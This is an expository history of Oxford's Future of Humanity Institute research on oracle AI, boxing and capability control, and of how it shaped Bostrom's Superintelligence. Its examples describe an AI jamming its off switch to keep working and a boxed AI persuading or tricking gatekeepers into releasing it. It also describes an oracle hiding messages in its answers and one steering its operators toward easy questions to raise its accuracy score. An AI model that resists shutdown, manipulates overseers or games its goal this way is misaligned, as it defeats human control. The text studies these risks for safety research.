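# How Oxford's work on oracle AI and capability control fed into Bostrom's Superintelligence

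## The people, the texts and the control problem

Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines whose general intelligence far exceeds any human's, and how people might survive building one. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, devotes the ninth chapter to methods for controlling such machines. In the tenth he sorts the machines into four types, which he calls castes: oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Several of these ideas had already appeared in papers from his own institute, many of them by his colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. It is awkward to judge how much the book owes to that earlier work, because Bostrom co-wrote the main paper.

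### The institute and the three authors

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about humanity's prospects. Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, and directed it throughout. According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

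Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. In its early years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Artificial intelligence became central to its work around 2010, partly by accident. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate project. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts as he wrote, "spinning off parallel research papers".

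Bostrom, born in 1973, studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg, took his doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics, and came to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow in 2003. Sandberg, also Swedish, has a doctorate in computational neuroscience. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of a journalist's book on people who work on catastrophic risk (Ough, 2025), dates his interview to July 2005 and his first day to January 2006. He stayed until the Future of Humanity Institute closed. For a time he and Bostrom both lodged in the home of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit.

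The dates of Armstrong's time at FHI are less clear. A mathematician by training, he became a research fellow in September 2011, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, and Sandberg also gives 2011. But FHI had published a technical report of his in 2010, and he was already thinking about the subject while he worked elsewhere. An undated abstract for an Oxford talk lists him as a senior researcher at InhibOx, a drug-discovery company. In it, he proposes to reduce the "hard problem of friendliness" in AI to "the somewhat easier problem of trust". His influence on Bostrom could therefore have begun before FHI employed him. His departure date is even less clear. ReligionLink's *Stuart Armstrong* lists him at FHI from 2020 to 2022, but the 2020 start date is plainly wrong, so the 2022 end date deserves only modest confidence. He later co-founded a company, Aligned AI.

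### The control problem

Bostrom opens his book with a fable, which his publisher also released separately as an extract. In *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014), a flock of sparrows decides that life would be easier with an owl to help build the nests and look after the old and the young. They set out to find an owl's egg. Scronkfinkle, a fretful sparrow, objects that they should work out how to tame an owl before bringing one home. The others go anyway, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

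The control problem is how to keep a system much more capable than its makers from doing harm. Bostrom distinguishes it from the more familiar problem of a sponsor making sure that a project's engineers act in the sponsor's interest. Sponsors can use contracts, audits and dismissal for that, but these were designed for people, and a machine that can out-think the auditors may evade them all. Bostrom also compares our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humans have one advantage that gorillas lacked, because they make the first move and can choose the machine's starting conditions.

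Why expect harm at all, if nobody builds malice in? The usual answer runs through a model from economics and decision theory. On this model an AI is an agent with a utility function, a rule *U* that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that better meet the machine's goals. For each action *a* open to it, the agent estimates how probable each outcome *o* would be, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility:

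$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose a machine runs a paperclip factory, and its utility *U* is the number of clips it makes in a year. It makes 1,000 if it runs all year, but there is a probability of 0.2 that the operators get nervous and switch it off halfway, which leaves 500. Its expected utility is then 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 500 = 900. If it could jam the off switch, it would lose 10 clips in working time but would certainly run all year, giving a utility of 990. The machine therefore jams the switch solely because doing so produces more clips on average, as its utility function has no term for survival or for the operators.

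The numbers here are only an illustration, but the paperclip factory is Bostrom's own example and long predates the book. In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, he defended two general claims behind such examples. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Neither claim implies that every AI will fit the model of an agent with a utility function. The question about the tool, the fourth of Bostrom's castes, is whether some useful systems might not fit that model.

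### Two families of control, four castes

The formula also helps explain the book's main division among methods of control. Capability control limits what the system can do, whatever its goals are. In the factory, the designers would put the switch behind a locked door, which removes jamming it from the machine's possible actions. Motivation selection shapes the goals themselves. The designers would leave the switch within reach and rewrite *U* so that jamming it no longer scores higher. The fit with the formula is rough, because Bostrom counts incentives, such as rewards for good behaviour, as capability control, and these change the consequences of the machine's choices without changing its options or goals.

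Bostrom also explained the division to the press. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reports him describing "two broad classes" of method, one of which limits a machine's capability, for example by denying it Internet access or robotic arms. He thought such limits were useful in the early stages of building a machine but did not expect them to hold for long against a superintelligence, which might trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out.

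The castes divide AI systems by how they act on the world, and the definitions are short. An online reading group's summary of the tenth chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, gives the first two almost as bare formulas:

- An oracle does nothing but answer questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world for broad, long-range goals.
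- A tool works like ordinary software and does not pursue goals as an agent.

An oracle asked about malaria would describe a vaccine. A genie would produce the vaccine on command and then stop. A sovereign given the general task of improving human health might decide by itself to tackle malaria first, then move on to other diseases. A tool would be something like a very good program for designing molecules, run by a chemist.

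The four castes overlap. An oracle might be a tool with no goals of its own, or a full agent whose only permitted action is to answer. A pocket calculator is already an oracle with superhuman ability in one narrow field. Either of the two families of control can also apply to a caste, since one can restrain an oracle by confining it, shaping its goals, or both. The list of castes and the list of restraints could therefore have come from different people.

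### The blog, the forum and the Singularity Institute

People also worked on these ideas outside Oxford, and many of the same people argued about them publicly online years before the book. Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality and the future, began on 20 November 2006. Sandberg treats it as part of FHI's outreach, while according to the *Timeline* the economist Robin Hanson started it with some early support from FHI. Its early list of contributors included Bostrom, Sandberg, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI and rationality, but not Armstrong. In February 2009 the forum LessWrong grew out of the blog, with FHI as a sponsor, though FHI staff contributed little to it directly at first.

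Yudkowsky already had ties to the Oxford group. According to Ough, he, Bostrom and Sandberg had all belonged to the Extropians, an online community that Bostrom joined in the 1990s. Its members were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom and had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit that worked on making advanced AI safe and was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

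The Singularity Institute's contribution is easy to underrate because its early texts were web pages, while FHI's were journal articles. The main Oxford paper, *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), cites Yudkowsky's institute publications of 2001 and 2002 and thanks him by name for his help. FHI in turn hosted a week-long MIRI mathematics workshop in November 2013, and Armstrong wrote a short popular book, *Smarter Than Us*, at MIRI's request, according to the author's note on Everand's *Stuart Armstrong*. Sandberg makes the modest claim that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", which leaves open the possibility that an idea published in Oxford began in somebody else's blog comment.

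### The main texts, 2001 to 2014

Most of the Oxford dates below come from the publication list of the Future of Humanity Institute.

- 2001: Yudkowsky, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a Singularity Institute text on a machine that improves its own design.
- 2002: Yudkowsky, *The AI-Box Experiment*, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it.
- 2008: Yudkowsky, *Dreams of Friendliness*, a blog post against the oracle as an easy way out of the control problem.
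- 2010: Armstrong, *Utility Indifference*, an FHI technical report on adjusting an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by influencing a chosen event.
- January 2011: Bostrom, an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, which circulated among participants at an FHI conference.
- 2012: Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will*, on the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, in the journal *Minds and Machines*.
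- 2012: Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, *Thinking Inside the Box*, on controlling and using an oracle, later the same year in the same journal.
- 2013: Armstrong, *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis.
- 2013: Armstrong, *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper of his own on the oracle.
- 2014: Armstrong, *Smarter Than Us*, the popular book for MIRI.
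- 2014: Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, from Oxford University Press.

According to the list's entry for January 2011, other people had a draft of the book well over a year before the 2012 Oracle AI paper came out. Sandberg also describes a study group that produced papers while it discussed the book. Some material may therefore have gone from the manuscript into the papers, rather than only from colleagues' published papers into the book. The draft's date doesn't show which passages it contained, and the book could have changed a great deal over the next three years.

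### What could settle a question of credit

If a distinction in Bostrom's ninth chapter also appears in the 2012 Oracle AI paper, the overlap doesn't show whether Bostrom drew on his colleagues or reused his own work. Armstrong may have thought of it and Bostrom later adopted it, or Bostrom may have contributed it to the paper and then used it again. It may also have come up in a conversation among Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in which case asking whose idea it was makes little sense. The order of names on the paper helps a little. Armstrong, Sandberg, Bostrom is not alphabetical, so somebody chose it, and the first place usually goes to whoever did most of the writing. The last place may mean the smallest share, but in many sciences it goes to the head of the group, which Bostrom also was.

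A dated earlier text is the firmest evidence available. It proves that an idea was in writing by a certain date and whose name was on it, but it cannot prove that a later writer got the idea there. It is most useful when the text has a single author, because credit doesn't have to be divided. The 2010 report on utility indifference, for example, carries only Armstrong's name. A dated text can also limit a vaguer claim. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with first suggesting the name "Oracle AI". Yudkowsky's 2008 post shows that the name was in use two years before Armstrong's first FHI report, but not who coined it.

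An explicit citation shows that the author knew the earlier text and thought readers should know of it. The author may be acknowledging a debt or only pointing to a longer treatment. A missing citation proves much less than people tend to assume, particularly among colleagues who share an office and talk all day. When Bostrom cites the 2012 Oracle AI paper, he is crediting Armstrong and Sandberg but also citing himself, so even a generous footnote doesn't show who contributed what.

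The remaining evidence is the testimony of the people who were there. It is the only evidence of what was said in conversation, and a good deal happened that way at FHI, in front of the whiteboards that Sandberg calls the institute's "shared brains". But people can misremember or overstate their own part. Sandberg co-wrote the paper in question, wrote his history ten years after the book appeared, and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough tells the same story of the chapter that outgrew its book, but he had read Sandberg's history and quotes from it, so the two accounts are not independent. Ough also describes how the senior researchers thought, and says Bostrom's gift was to turn "roiling, nebulous concepts into categories". This description doesn't show where any of the four castes came from, though it is easy to imagine someone with that gift producing such a scheme.

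## Oracle AI at Oxford before the book, 2001 to 2012

### Machines that check other machines

Neither Sandberg nor Armstrong started out with oracles. In June 2001, according to a list of his talks from the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg spoke on "Friendly Superintelligence" at Extro5, a conference in San Jose. Armstrong later summed up the talk's approach in his paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* as "balancing superagents or institutions". This is an old political idea, that no agent has to be perfectly trustworthy if others can hold it in check, as courts and parliaments restrain a president.

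The agents may prefer to make a deal, though. This came up in 2008 in the comments under Yudkowsky's blog post *Dreams of Friendliness*, when a reader proposed a network of AIs with competing goals. A machine that wanted to cover the universe in smiley faces would get in the way of millions of others, which would have good reason to report or obstruct it. A commenter named Carl answered that the AIs could profit most by forming the smallest coalition able to win, and that humans were unlikely to be in it. Robin, presumably the economist Robin Hanson, disagreed. People find it hard to exclude others from the institutions that help them cooperate, and he expected AIs that used similar institutions to have the same difficulty. Carl pointed to North Korea, where the regime can let millions starve so long as it pays its soldiers. Rulers who live off taxes have a reason to keep their subjects alive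 only while human labour earns enough to live on.

Armstrong's first proposal also used machines to check machines, but arranged them in a line rather than a balance. The manuscript, *Chaining God*, dates from October 2007, before he joined FHI. In March 2008 he posted a summary to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence that Yudkowsky had founded, and begged for comments, especially on the section about how the paper might be wrong. Armstrong (2008) assumed that machines able to improve themselves are possible and would far exceed anything humans can imagine. He argued that no simple goal would make such a machine safe, whether it was a single wish or coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

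Armstrong's alternative was a chain of machines, each somewhat cleverer than the last. The humans need to understand only the first, which is not much cleverer than they are. It vets the second machine but stays at its own level, so that it can still explain itself to the humans and still understand the machine above it. The second vets the third in the same way, and so on up to a machine he called the GodAI.

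*AGI Chaining*, an entry by Alex_Altair on LessWrong's wiki, lists what Armstrong would do when a link in the chain fails. If a machine at any level is reported as untrustworthy, by itself or by another machine, the chain gathers diagnostic information and the operators start again from scratch. They also restart if the machines pass every integrity check but still behave badly. If the chain can prevent the operators from switching it off, the operators can only try to negotiate. If repeated attempts fail, they have at least done some safe research, and must choose between stopping there and accepting a machine they cannot trust. If a link breaks without anyone noticing, humanity is "probably doomed".

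The last case is the worrying one, because small risks add up along a chain. Suppose each machine independently has a 99% chance of judging its successor correctly. The probability that twenty judgements in a row are all correct is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The real figure could be much worse, since the machines descend from one another and may share a blind spot.

LessWrong also records the drawbacks that Armstrong accepted. Supervision at every level would slow development, and a chain that learned only from present human values was unlikely to produce anything near the best possible future. In his post to the list, Armstrong described the procedure as political, because the result would depend on human decisions along the way. He was prepared to give up the ideal outcome for a very good one that killed nobody.

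The top machine in "Chaining God" would spend much of its time doing an oracle's work, although the paper does not propose an oracle. Armstrong thought humans were clueless at predicting the consequences of a moral system but good at judging a consequence once it was described to them. So the GodAI would work out each moral system's consequences, and people would say whether they could accept them. In the abstract of his Oxford talk on the same scheme, Armstrong also recommended it as a framework to which others could easily add further precautions. He later defended oracles for the same reason, arguing that an imperfect safeguard is worth having if it leaves room for more.

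### Why an oracle still needs goals

Yudkowsky published *Dreams of Friendliness* at the end of August 2008, a few months after Armstrong's post to SL4. People kept suggesting to him that a superintelligence which only answered questions would need no goals and would therefore be harmless. He replied that answering hard questions takes a great deal of goal-directed work. The machine has to decide what to find out, which methods to try and how to pick one answer from the vast number of possible ones. If it reached superintelligence by rewriting its own code, it also had to choose the rewrites. Almost any random arrangement of a computer's memory would do none of this, so something in the machine must be steering it towards a very small target. He called whatever does the steering an optimization process.

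He also explained why the suggestion sounds natural. When somebody asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't feel that you wanted anything. But you wanted to answer, and you could only because you had bought a watch and had learned as an infant to turn your head. People imagine the oracle by analogy with themselves, so they leave out what they don't notice themselves doing.

A goal of answering questions can lead to harmful intermediate goals. LessWrong's wiki gives the standard illustration of an oracle that wants correct beliefs. More computing power would let it form more of them, so it might turn all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, killing everyone. Yudkowsky's example in *Dreams of Friendliness* is a universe full of tiny users asking tiny questions that take little time or computation to answer.

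The usual next move is to forbid the machine any effect on the world except through its answers. One version gives every other effect infinite negative utility. Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer cannot think without moving electrons and spinning a disk. The disk's gravity shifts nearby objects by distances on the scale of a neutron, and in a chaotic world tiny shifts can grow into large ones. The expected-utility formula then breaks down. If every action *a* has some probability *p* above zero of causing a forbidden effect, and any other result is worth some finite amount *u*, then

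$$EU(a) = p \cdot (-\infty) + (1-p)\,u = -\infty$$

for every action. All the machine's options tie, and the formula no longer recommends any of them. An engineer would naturally want to exempt effects that are too small to matter, but "too small to matter" is a human judgement, and somebody would have to define it for the machine.

Yudkowsky claimed that getting a machine to answer questions "the way the programmers meant them", and to do nothing else of consequence, is itself a large technical problem in what he called Friendly AI, the design of AI that reliably acts for human good. He did not claim that oracles are impossible. As a test case, he imagined asking an oracle for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. If the oracle can answer correctly, its builders have already solved the whole problem.

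In the comments, somebody named Shane described a much more passive system, which would take in data, update one enormous probability distribution and halt. Users would then look up whatever they wanted to know. He compared it to a very fancy version of the file compressor GZIP. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligent predictor has to run models of whatever it predicts. If you ask it what a typical unfriendly AI would do, its distribution may contain a running unfriendly AI, which could arrange its output to tempt or deceive whoever reads it. Shane remained unconvinced that the machine itself was the danger, though he agreed that people might misuse it or be tempted to make it more active. Another commenter wanted to remove motivation altogether and keep only the part that helps a user make sense of data, and called the result a tool.

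Other readers worried less about the oracle's goals than about its advice. One wrote that if someone asks how to harvest grain more efficiently, the best answer may be a robot, complete with the program to run it. Whoever runs that program may have let the oracle out of its box. An operator could ban every question involving computers, but the oracle would then be usable for only a shrinking part of the world. One commenter saw a single good use for an oracle that was already friendly, which was to review its makers' plans for a free AI, because a bug that would be fatal in the free version might do no great harm in a machine that only talks.

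### Bostrom and the name

The December 2024 version of LessWrong's wiki still credited Bostrom with the name "Oracle AI", but gave no date or source text. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki says that he was "apparently" the first to suggest the proposal itself. It recommends his 2014 book and a LessWrong post from March 2012, both of which are too late to prove this.

The broader claim is hard to believe. By 2008 Yudkowsky was already writing about what happens "when someone reinvents the Oracle AI", so plenty of people must have reached the idea independently. One of his commenters suggested calling it a Brazen Head, after the brass head of medieval legend that could answer any question. Alan Turing had already used the word "oracle" in the 1930s for an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary machine can settle. Bostrom's contribution may have been to apply the word to a superintelligence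 that people would build for safety's sake.

The best early evidence is a reply in the comments under *Dreams of Friendliness*. A reader with the username pdf23ds had asked whether it would be worth making the first friendly AI an oracle, or whether that would only add "another two bits of safety" to the fifty that the theory already provided. If each bit halves the chance of disaster, fifty bits reduce it to about one in a quadrillion, and two more reduce it to a quarter of that. The reply says that Bostrom "thinks that the Oracle AI concept might be important", so its writer reconsiders the idea "every year or so" and asks how much safety it would add. He does this because Bostrom is one of the few people he does not lightly disagree with, even in the writer's own field. He adds that the proper name would be a Friendly Oracle AI, because the designers would still have to do all the theoretical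 work.

The writer is almost certainly Yudkowsky, because he answers a question for the post's author and calls the subject his own field, and Shane addresses "Eli" when taking up the remark about Bostrom. A later reader dates the comment to August 2008. The same reader thought "Pdf" meant a file and asked whether it was the 2012 Oracle AI paper, but someone explained that it was short for a username.

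If Yudkowsky returned to the idea every year or so because of Bostrom, then Bostrom must have been recommending it by 2007, and probably earlier. That puts his interest in oracles well before Armstrong's first report for FHI, and perhaps before "Chaining God". The comment doesn't show who chose the name, and Shane suspected that Bostrom had something much more limited in mind than the machine Yudkowsky was attacking. Still, the wiki's claim fits the comment well and comes from a community that Yudkowsky founded and FHI sponsored, so it is more likely right than wrong. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong calls it "the so-called Oracle AI", mentions "AI-in-a-box" as another common term and credits nobody with either.

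### The 2012 Oracle AI paper

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had finished a version of their joint paper by 2011, when Armstrong cited it as accepted by *Minds and Machines*. The journal published the 26-page paper in 2012, with the subtitle changed from "Using and controlling an Oracle AI" to "Controlling and Using an Oracle AI". The published text cites Bostrom's book on superintelligence as "in preparation", so he was working on the paper and the book at the same time.

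"Thinking Inside the Box" asks whether a superintelligence could be too dangerous to set free but acceptable as an oracle. It says little about how such a machine would think and does not assume that it would maximise a utility function, but it makes three assumptions about the oracle's design. The first is that the oracle runs on hardware in a limited space, such as a computer, so that there is a definite thing to put in a box. The second is that its operators can shut it down without destroying the hardware and then easily restart it. This lets them return it to the same starting state after every question, and an oracle that forgets everything between sessions will find it harder to carry out a long plan. The third is that its background knowledge sits in a separate read-only module, which the operators can connect or disconnect to control how much it knows.

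These assumptions were fairly natural for computers in 2012, but each can fail. A program spread over many data centres has no single location, and a machine that learns from experience may not store its knowledge separately from its other parts.

An oracle is of little use unless its answers are accurate, but accuracy is hard to define. "Thinking Inside the Box" presents it as likely to be easier to secure than friendliness, yet most answers are more or less informative rather than true or false. Suppose a council asks whether a new law would reduce poverty in the city. "Yes" would be true if the law raised wages, but also if it raised rents and drove the poor out. A complete answer, covering every effect of the law on everybody, would be too long to read, so the oracle has to choose what to mention, and to choose well it needs some understanding of what the council cares about. Giving useful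 answers therefore involves part of the problem of human values, which the oracle was supposed to avoid.

The paper distinguished between predictions, which ask what will happen, perhaps if people take a certain course of action, and problems, which ask for a solution, such as a cure for cancer. A problem gives the oracle much more freedom, because the oracle can choose among many designs or plans, including ones with side effects that nobody thought to ask about. The request about harvesting grain is a problem in this sense. The 2008 comments draw a similar distinction, remarking that people would probably build a forecasting oracle before a question-answering one, and that it is not easy to put "How can I take over the world?" to a machine that only forecasts. It is impossible to say whether any of the paper's three authors had that remark in mind.

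Predictions carry a risk of their own, because people react to them. Imagine that an oracle publishes its forecast of a run on a bank. If it announces a 5% chance, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it announces 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 90%. Write *f(p)* for the true chance of a run once the public has heard the forecast *p*. An accurate forecast has to satisfy

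$$p = f(p)$$

and in this example both 5% and 90% do. The demand for accuracy cannot decide between them, so something else in the oracle's design will.

The people around the machine are another weakness. The best security rules are useless if staff ignore them, and the builders of an oracle are likely to overestimate how well they understand and control it. If several groups are racing to finish first, each has a reason to cut corners on safety. The oracle can exploit such weaknesses. In his own paper, Armstrong pointed out that altruism is no protection, because a clever machine can offer an altruist a world without poverty or disease. It can play on rivalries inside the project, or hand over a brilliant invention with a hidden flaw. It may not need to deceive anybody, since people may not dare to turn it off once the economy depends on its answers. He also cited experiments in which Yudkowsky,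 with only human intelligence, played a boxed AI and talked his way out in three of five attempts.

Most of the paper examines methods for confining and checking the oracle and for shaping its goals, and it judges few of them favourably. It describes the exercise as discouraging, because the physical barriers were necessary but insufficient and the other methods were variously inadequate, problematic or dangerous in themselves. Even so, it does not treat the problem as hopeless, since hardly anybody had worked on it and a little effort might achieve a lot. LessWrong's wiki fairly calls the conclusion "cautious".

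### Armstrong on his own

Armstrong's solo paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), is largely a shorter version of the joint one. He refers readers to the joint paper for the full treatment of several methods and thanks Sandberg and Bostrom, along with Yudkowsky, Hanson and others. His bibliography lists works on the threat of totalitarianism, biases in human judgement and the complexity of proving theorems, none of which he cites in the text. They are probably left over from a longer document, most likely the joint paper.

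The joint abstract says only that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI", while the abstract Armstrong wrote alone calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs". The two papers differ less than their abstracts suggest, because the joint paper's conclusion already says that accuracy and containment are strictly simpler problems than the safety of general AI, and Armstrong repeats that passage in his own.

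Following Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, Armstrong also imagines the operators facing many copies of a human-level AI, each trained in a different skill. A copy that grows tired or loses motivation can be replaced by one saved when it was at its best. The networked copies would form a "super-committee" that no group of humans could out-think. Copying and speed might therefore be enough to make AI dangerous, even if the disputed idea that a machine will rapidly redesign itself into something godlike is wrong.

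Armstrong considered whether such an AI was worth boxing, or whether all the effort should go into stopping people from building general AI. He thought a campaign to stop them would have a tiny but real effect, and gave three reasons for working on oracles as well. First, a good physical box would at least leave persuasion as the only way out. Second, other safeguards could be added to the box, as they could with the chain of 2008. Third, a safe oracle is a simpler goal than a safe free agent. The joint paper gives this reason too, but Armstrong also argues for it from the differences between people's values.

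### Is a safe oracle simpler?

Armstrong argues that if libertarians, communists, Kantians, religious groups and neo-Nazis each tried to build a free AI that they considered safe, the resulting machines would differ enormously, because each group would have to give its AI most of its own values. But they would all mean the same thing by a safe oracle, namely an AI that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. He says the difference between Hitler and Gandhi matters for a safe AI but not for a safe oracle.

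To estimate how much easier this makes the task, he borrows a measure from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity *K(x)* of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it. A free AI that is safe by the standards of some group *g* needs a specification that includes the group's values *V*<sub>g</sub>, while the oracle's specification leaves them out. Very roughly, then,

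$$K(\text{safe free AI for } g) \approx K(\text{shared requirements}) + K(V_g)$$

Human values are intricate, so the last term is large. Even if it were only 1,000 bits, about the length of a long sentence in ordinary computer text, a designer guessing at random would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely to find the right specification for the free AI than to find the shared part alone. Designers don't guess at random, and Armstrong says not to take the argument too literally, but he concludes from it that a general safe AI is "many orders of magnitude harder".

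The weakest step in the argument is inferring simplicity from agreement. If all the groups agree on what a safe oracle is, the definition does not depend on the values that divide them, but it may still depend on much that they share. People with very different values can agree on whether a picture shows a cat, yet computer scientists spent decades failing to write down a rule for recognising one. The list of shared requirements could be very long, and everyone would overlook its length because they take the requirements for granted.

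Yudkowsky made more or less this objection several years before Armstrong's paper appeared. "Answer questions" and "have no other effect on the world" look short because they are written for human readers, who supply the rest. A superintelligence may divide up the world quite differently, and physics doesn't distinguish a programmer's question from other events, or side effects that count from those that don't. Armstrong runs into the same difficulty later in his paper, when he tries to write rules for keeping the oracle in its box. The rules must let waste heat leave the box but not a laser beam, and their definition of "the oracle" has to include copies of its program, slightly altered copies and perhaps any other program that behaves the same way. The machine might also discover a new theory of physics in which the objects named in its rules do not exist.

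Armstrong concedes that, for designers who want to write a complete utility function, the friendliness problem for an oracle is "not much simpler" than for a free AI. Anyone who could design a fully friendly oracle could most likely design a friendly free AI, and so would not need the oracle. This is hard to reconcile with his claim of "many orders of magnitude", unless that claim covers only confinement and accuracy, as it does in his conclusion.

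So Armstrong and Yudkowsky largely agreed about the complete solution but disagreed about what to do without one. Armstrong thought that a partial solution was worth having, and that several imperfect safeguards could add up to a reasonable chance of survival. Yudkowsky had seen too many clever proposals reintroduce the original problem at the second step, and he doubted that a superintelligence could be safe in any merely passive way. The simplicity argument does not settle this disagreement, because it gives good reason to expect that an oracle's designers could leave some questions of value alone, particularly politically divisive ones, but little indication of how much work would remain. Stacking safeguards is also less reassuring if a single capacity, such as the ability to manipulate people, can defeat several of them at once.

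Other researchers took the oracle seriously before Bostrom's book came out. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey submitted in April 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) put it among the five most promising proposals for the medium term, together with regulation, merging humans with machines, confinement and deliberate weaknesses in an AI's motivation. They listed confinement and oracles separately because they considered confinement an external constraint and the oracle a matter of internal design. Armstrong had combined the two when he defined an oracle as "a confined AI with no physical manipulators". The difference matters for the comparison with the book, since an AI whose only goal is to answer questions differs from one that is locked in and can do nothing else. Sotala and Yampolskiy added in a footnote that *Superintelligence* had appeared too late for them to take properly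 into account.

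## From the oracle to four types of system

The 2012 Oracle AI paper mentions two other kinds of superintelligence in one sentence and does not return to them. Armstrong's solo paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, has nearly the same sentence. "Genies", which try to grant their owners' wishes, and sovereign AIs, which follow their own goals, are "obviously dangerous", while oracles "appear more benign". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom devotes a chapter (pages 145 to 158) to these three types and adds a fourth, the tool.

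The sentence doesn't show who thought of the names. Armstrong neither explains them nor presents them as new, so they may have been in use already. Bostrom was working on the book by then and may have put them into the joint paper himself.

Bostrom changed what the terms mean. In the two papers, a genie serves its owner and a sovereign serves itself. The book's sovereign has "an open-ended mandate to operate in the world". Since someone must give it that mandate, its goals may match its makers' exactly. Unlike a genie, it never has to wait for the next command. A sovereign was dangerous almost by definition in the papers, but the book's version could turn out to be the best of the four types if its mandate were a good one.

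Katja Grace, who led the online reading group, points out in *Superintelligence 15* that the new definition of a sovereign is wide. It would include an AI that worked in an office and never took over anything, and even an ordinary person, if that person were artificial. She tries placing the castes on two scales, one for how far a system acts on a set of preferences and one for how far humans keep a say in what it does. The castes don't quite fit, because tools fall in two places. Bostrom warns in an endnote that the names are only labels and shouldn't be taken seriously as analogies.

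### What an oracle may answer

Suppose a manufacturer wants to halve the cost of its batteries and can consult an oracle. It could ask whether a cheaper metal in one electrode would halve the cost, and get a yes or a no. Or it could ask how to halve the cost, and get a design. Bostrom allows for both kinds of oracle. A yes-or-no oracle needs a single bit for its best guess and perhaps a few more to show its confidence. An oracle that takes open-ended questions also needs a way to rank true answers by how informative they are. His example of a true but useless answer is an election forecast that lists the projected positions and momenta of nearby particles.

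The same ranking problem had already come up in the joint paper's attempt to define accuracy. In his solo paper, Armstrong also proposed restricting answers, but for a different reason. He wanted to limit the oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" so that it would need much longer to persuade anybody of anything, because every extra option gives it more room for a hidden message. One answer out of three carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, while a probability given to three figures can take roughly a thousand values and carries about 10 bits. Armstrong allowed that a probability might still be worth the risk, since the operators would need fewer follow-up questions. Bostrom's comparison table lists another advantage of yes/no questions, which is that nobody has to define a useful answer.

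Bostrom also considers oracles that know only one subject, which Armstrong's paper does not discuss. A mathematics oracle might accept questions only in a formal language but instantly solve almost any problem that human mathematicians could solve by working together for a century. A general oracle has to understand ordinary language, a task Bostrom calls AI-complete, meaning as hard as building general AI. Anyone who solved it could probably also build a machine that understands fairly well what people intend. A general oracle is therefore less of a shortcut than it looks, because its builders would already have much of what they need for a well-behaved genie.

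The oracle also needs a goal, and the obvious one, being right as often as possible, is dangerous. Suppose the oracle expects 1,000 questions and answers hard ones correctly 60% of the time and easy ones 99% of the time. If it answers hard questions honestly, it gets about 600 right. If it uses its first answer to persuade its operators to ask only easy questions, it gets about 989 right. Bostrom proposes giving the machine the goal of answering one question, already loaded into its memory, and then terminating. A misleading first answer would then make it fail at its entire goal. The operators reset the machine to ask another question.

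The joint paper already included the reset as a guard against long plans. Armstrong had also suggested a high discount rate, so that the oracle would care little about the distant future. The one-question goal has a similar effect but is simpler. Bostrom also proposes that the oracle use only a stored body of information, such as a snapshot of the Internet, and a fixed number of computing steps. These limits resemble Armstrong's rules about time limits and specific resources. Bostrom shares his worry that a scientific revolution inside the machine could make such rules meaningless.

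### Checking an oracle you don't trust

An oracle that might lie can still be useful if its answers are easier to check than to find. Bostrom's main example is a mathematical proof, which may take superhuman insight to find but which a simple program can check step by step. The battery is only partly easy to check. The manufacturer can build a few dozen cells and measure what they cost and how much charge they hold, but it would take decades to learn whether they poison the groundwater under a landfill.

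Where checking is expensive, the operators can check a sample. Armstrong had already described this in his solo paper. If a fraction *q* of the answers are false, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With *n* = 1,000, Armstrong's own figure, and *q* = 0.3%, this comes to about 5%. A clean sample therefore makes it unlikely that more than a few answers in a thousand are false, however many the oracle has given. It protects far less against a single important lie. If the oracle gave a million answers and lied once, a sample of 1,000 would miss the lie 99.9% of the time.

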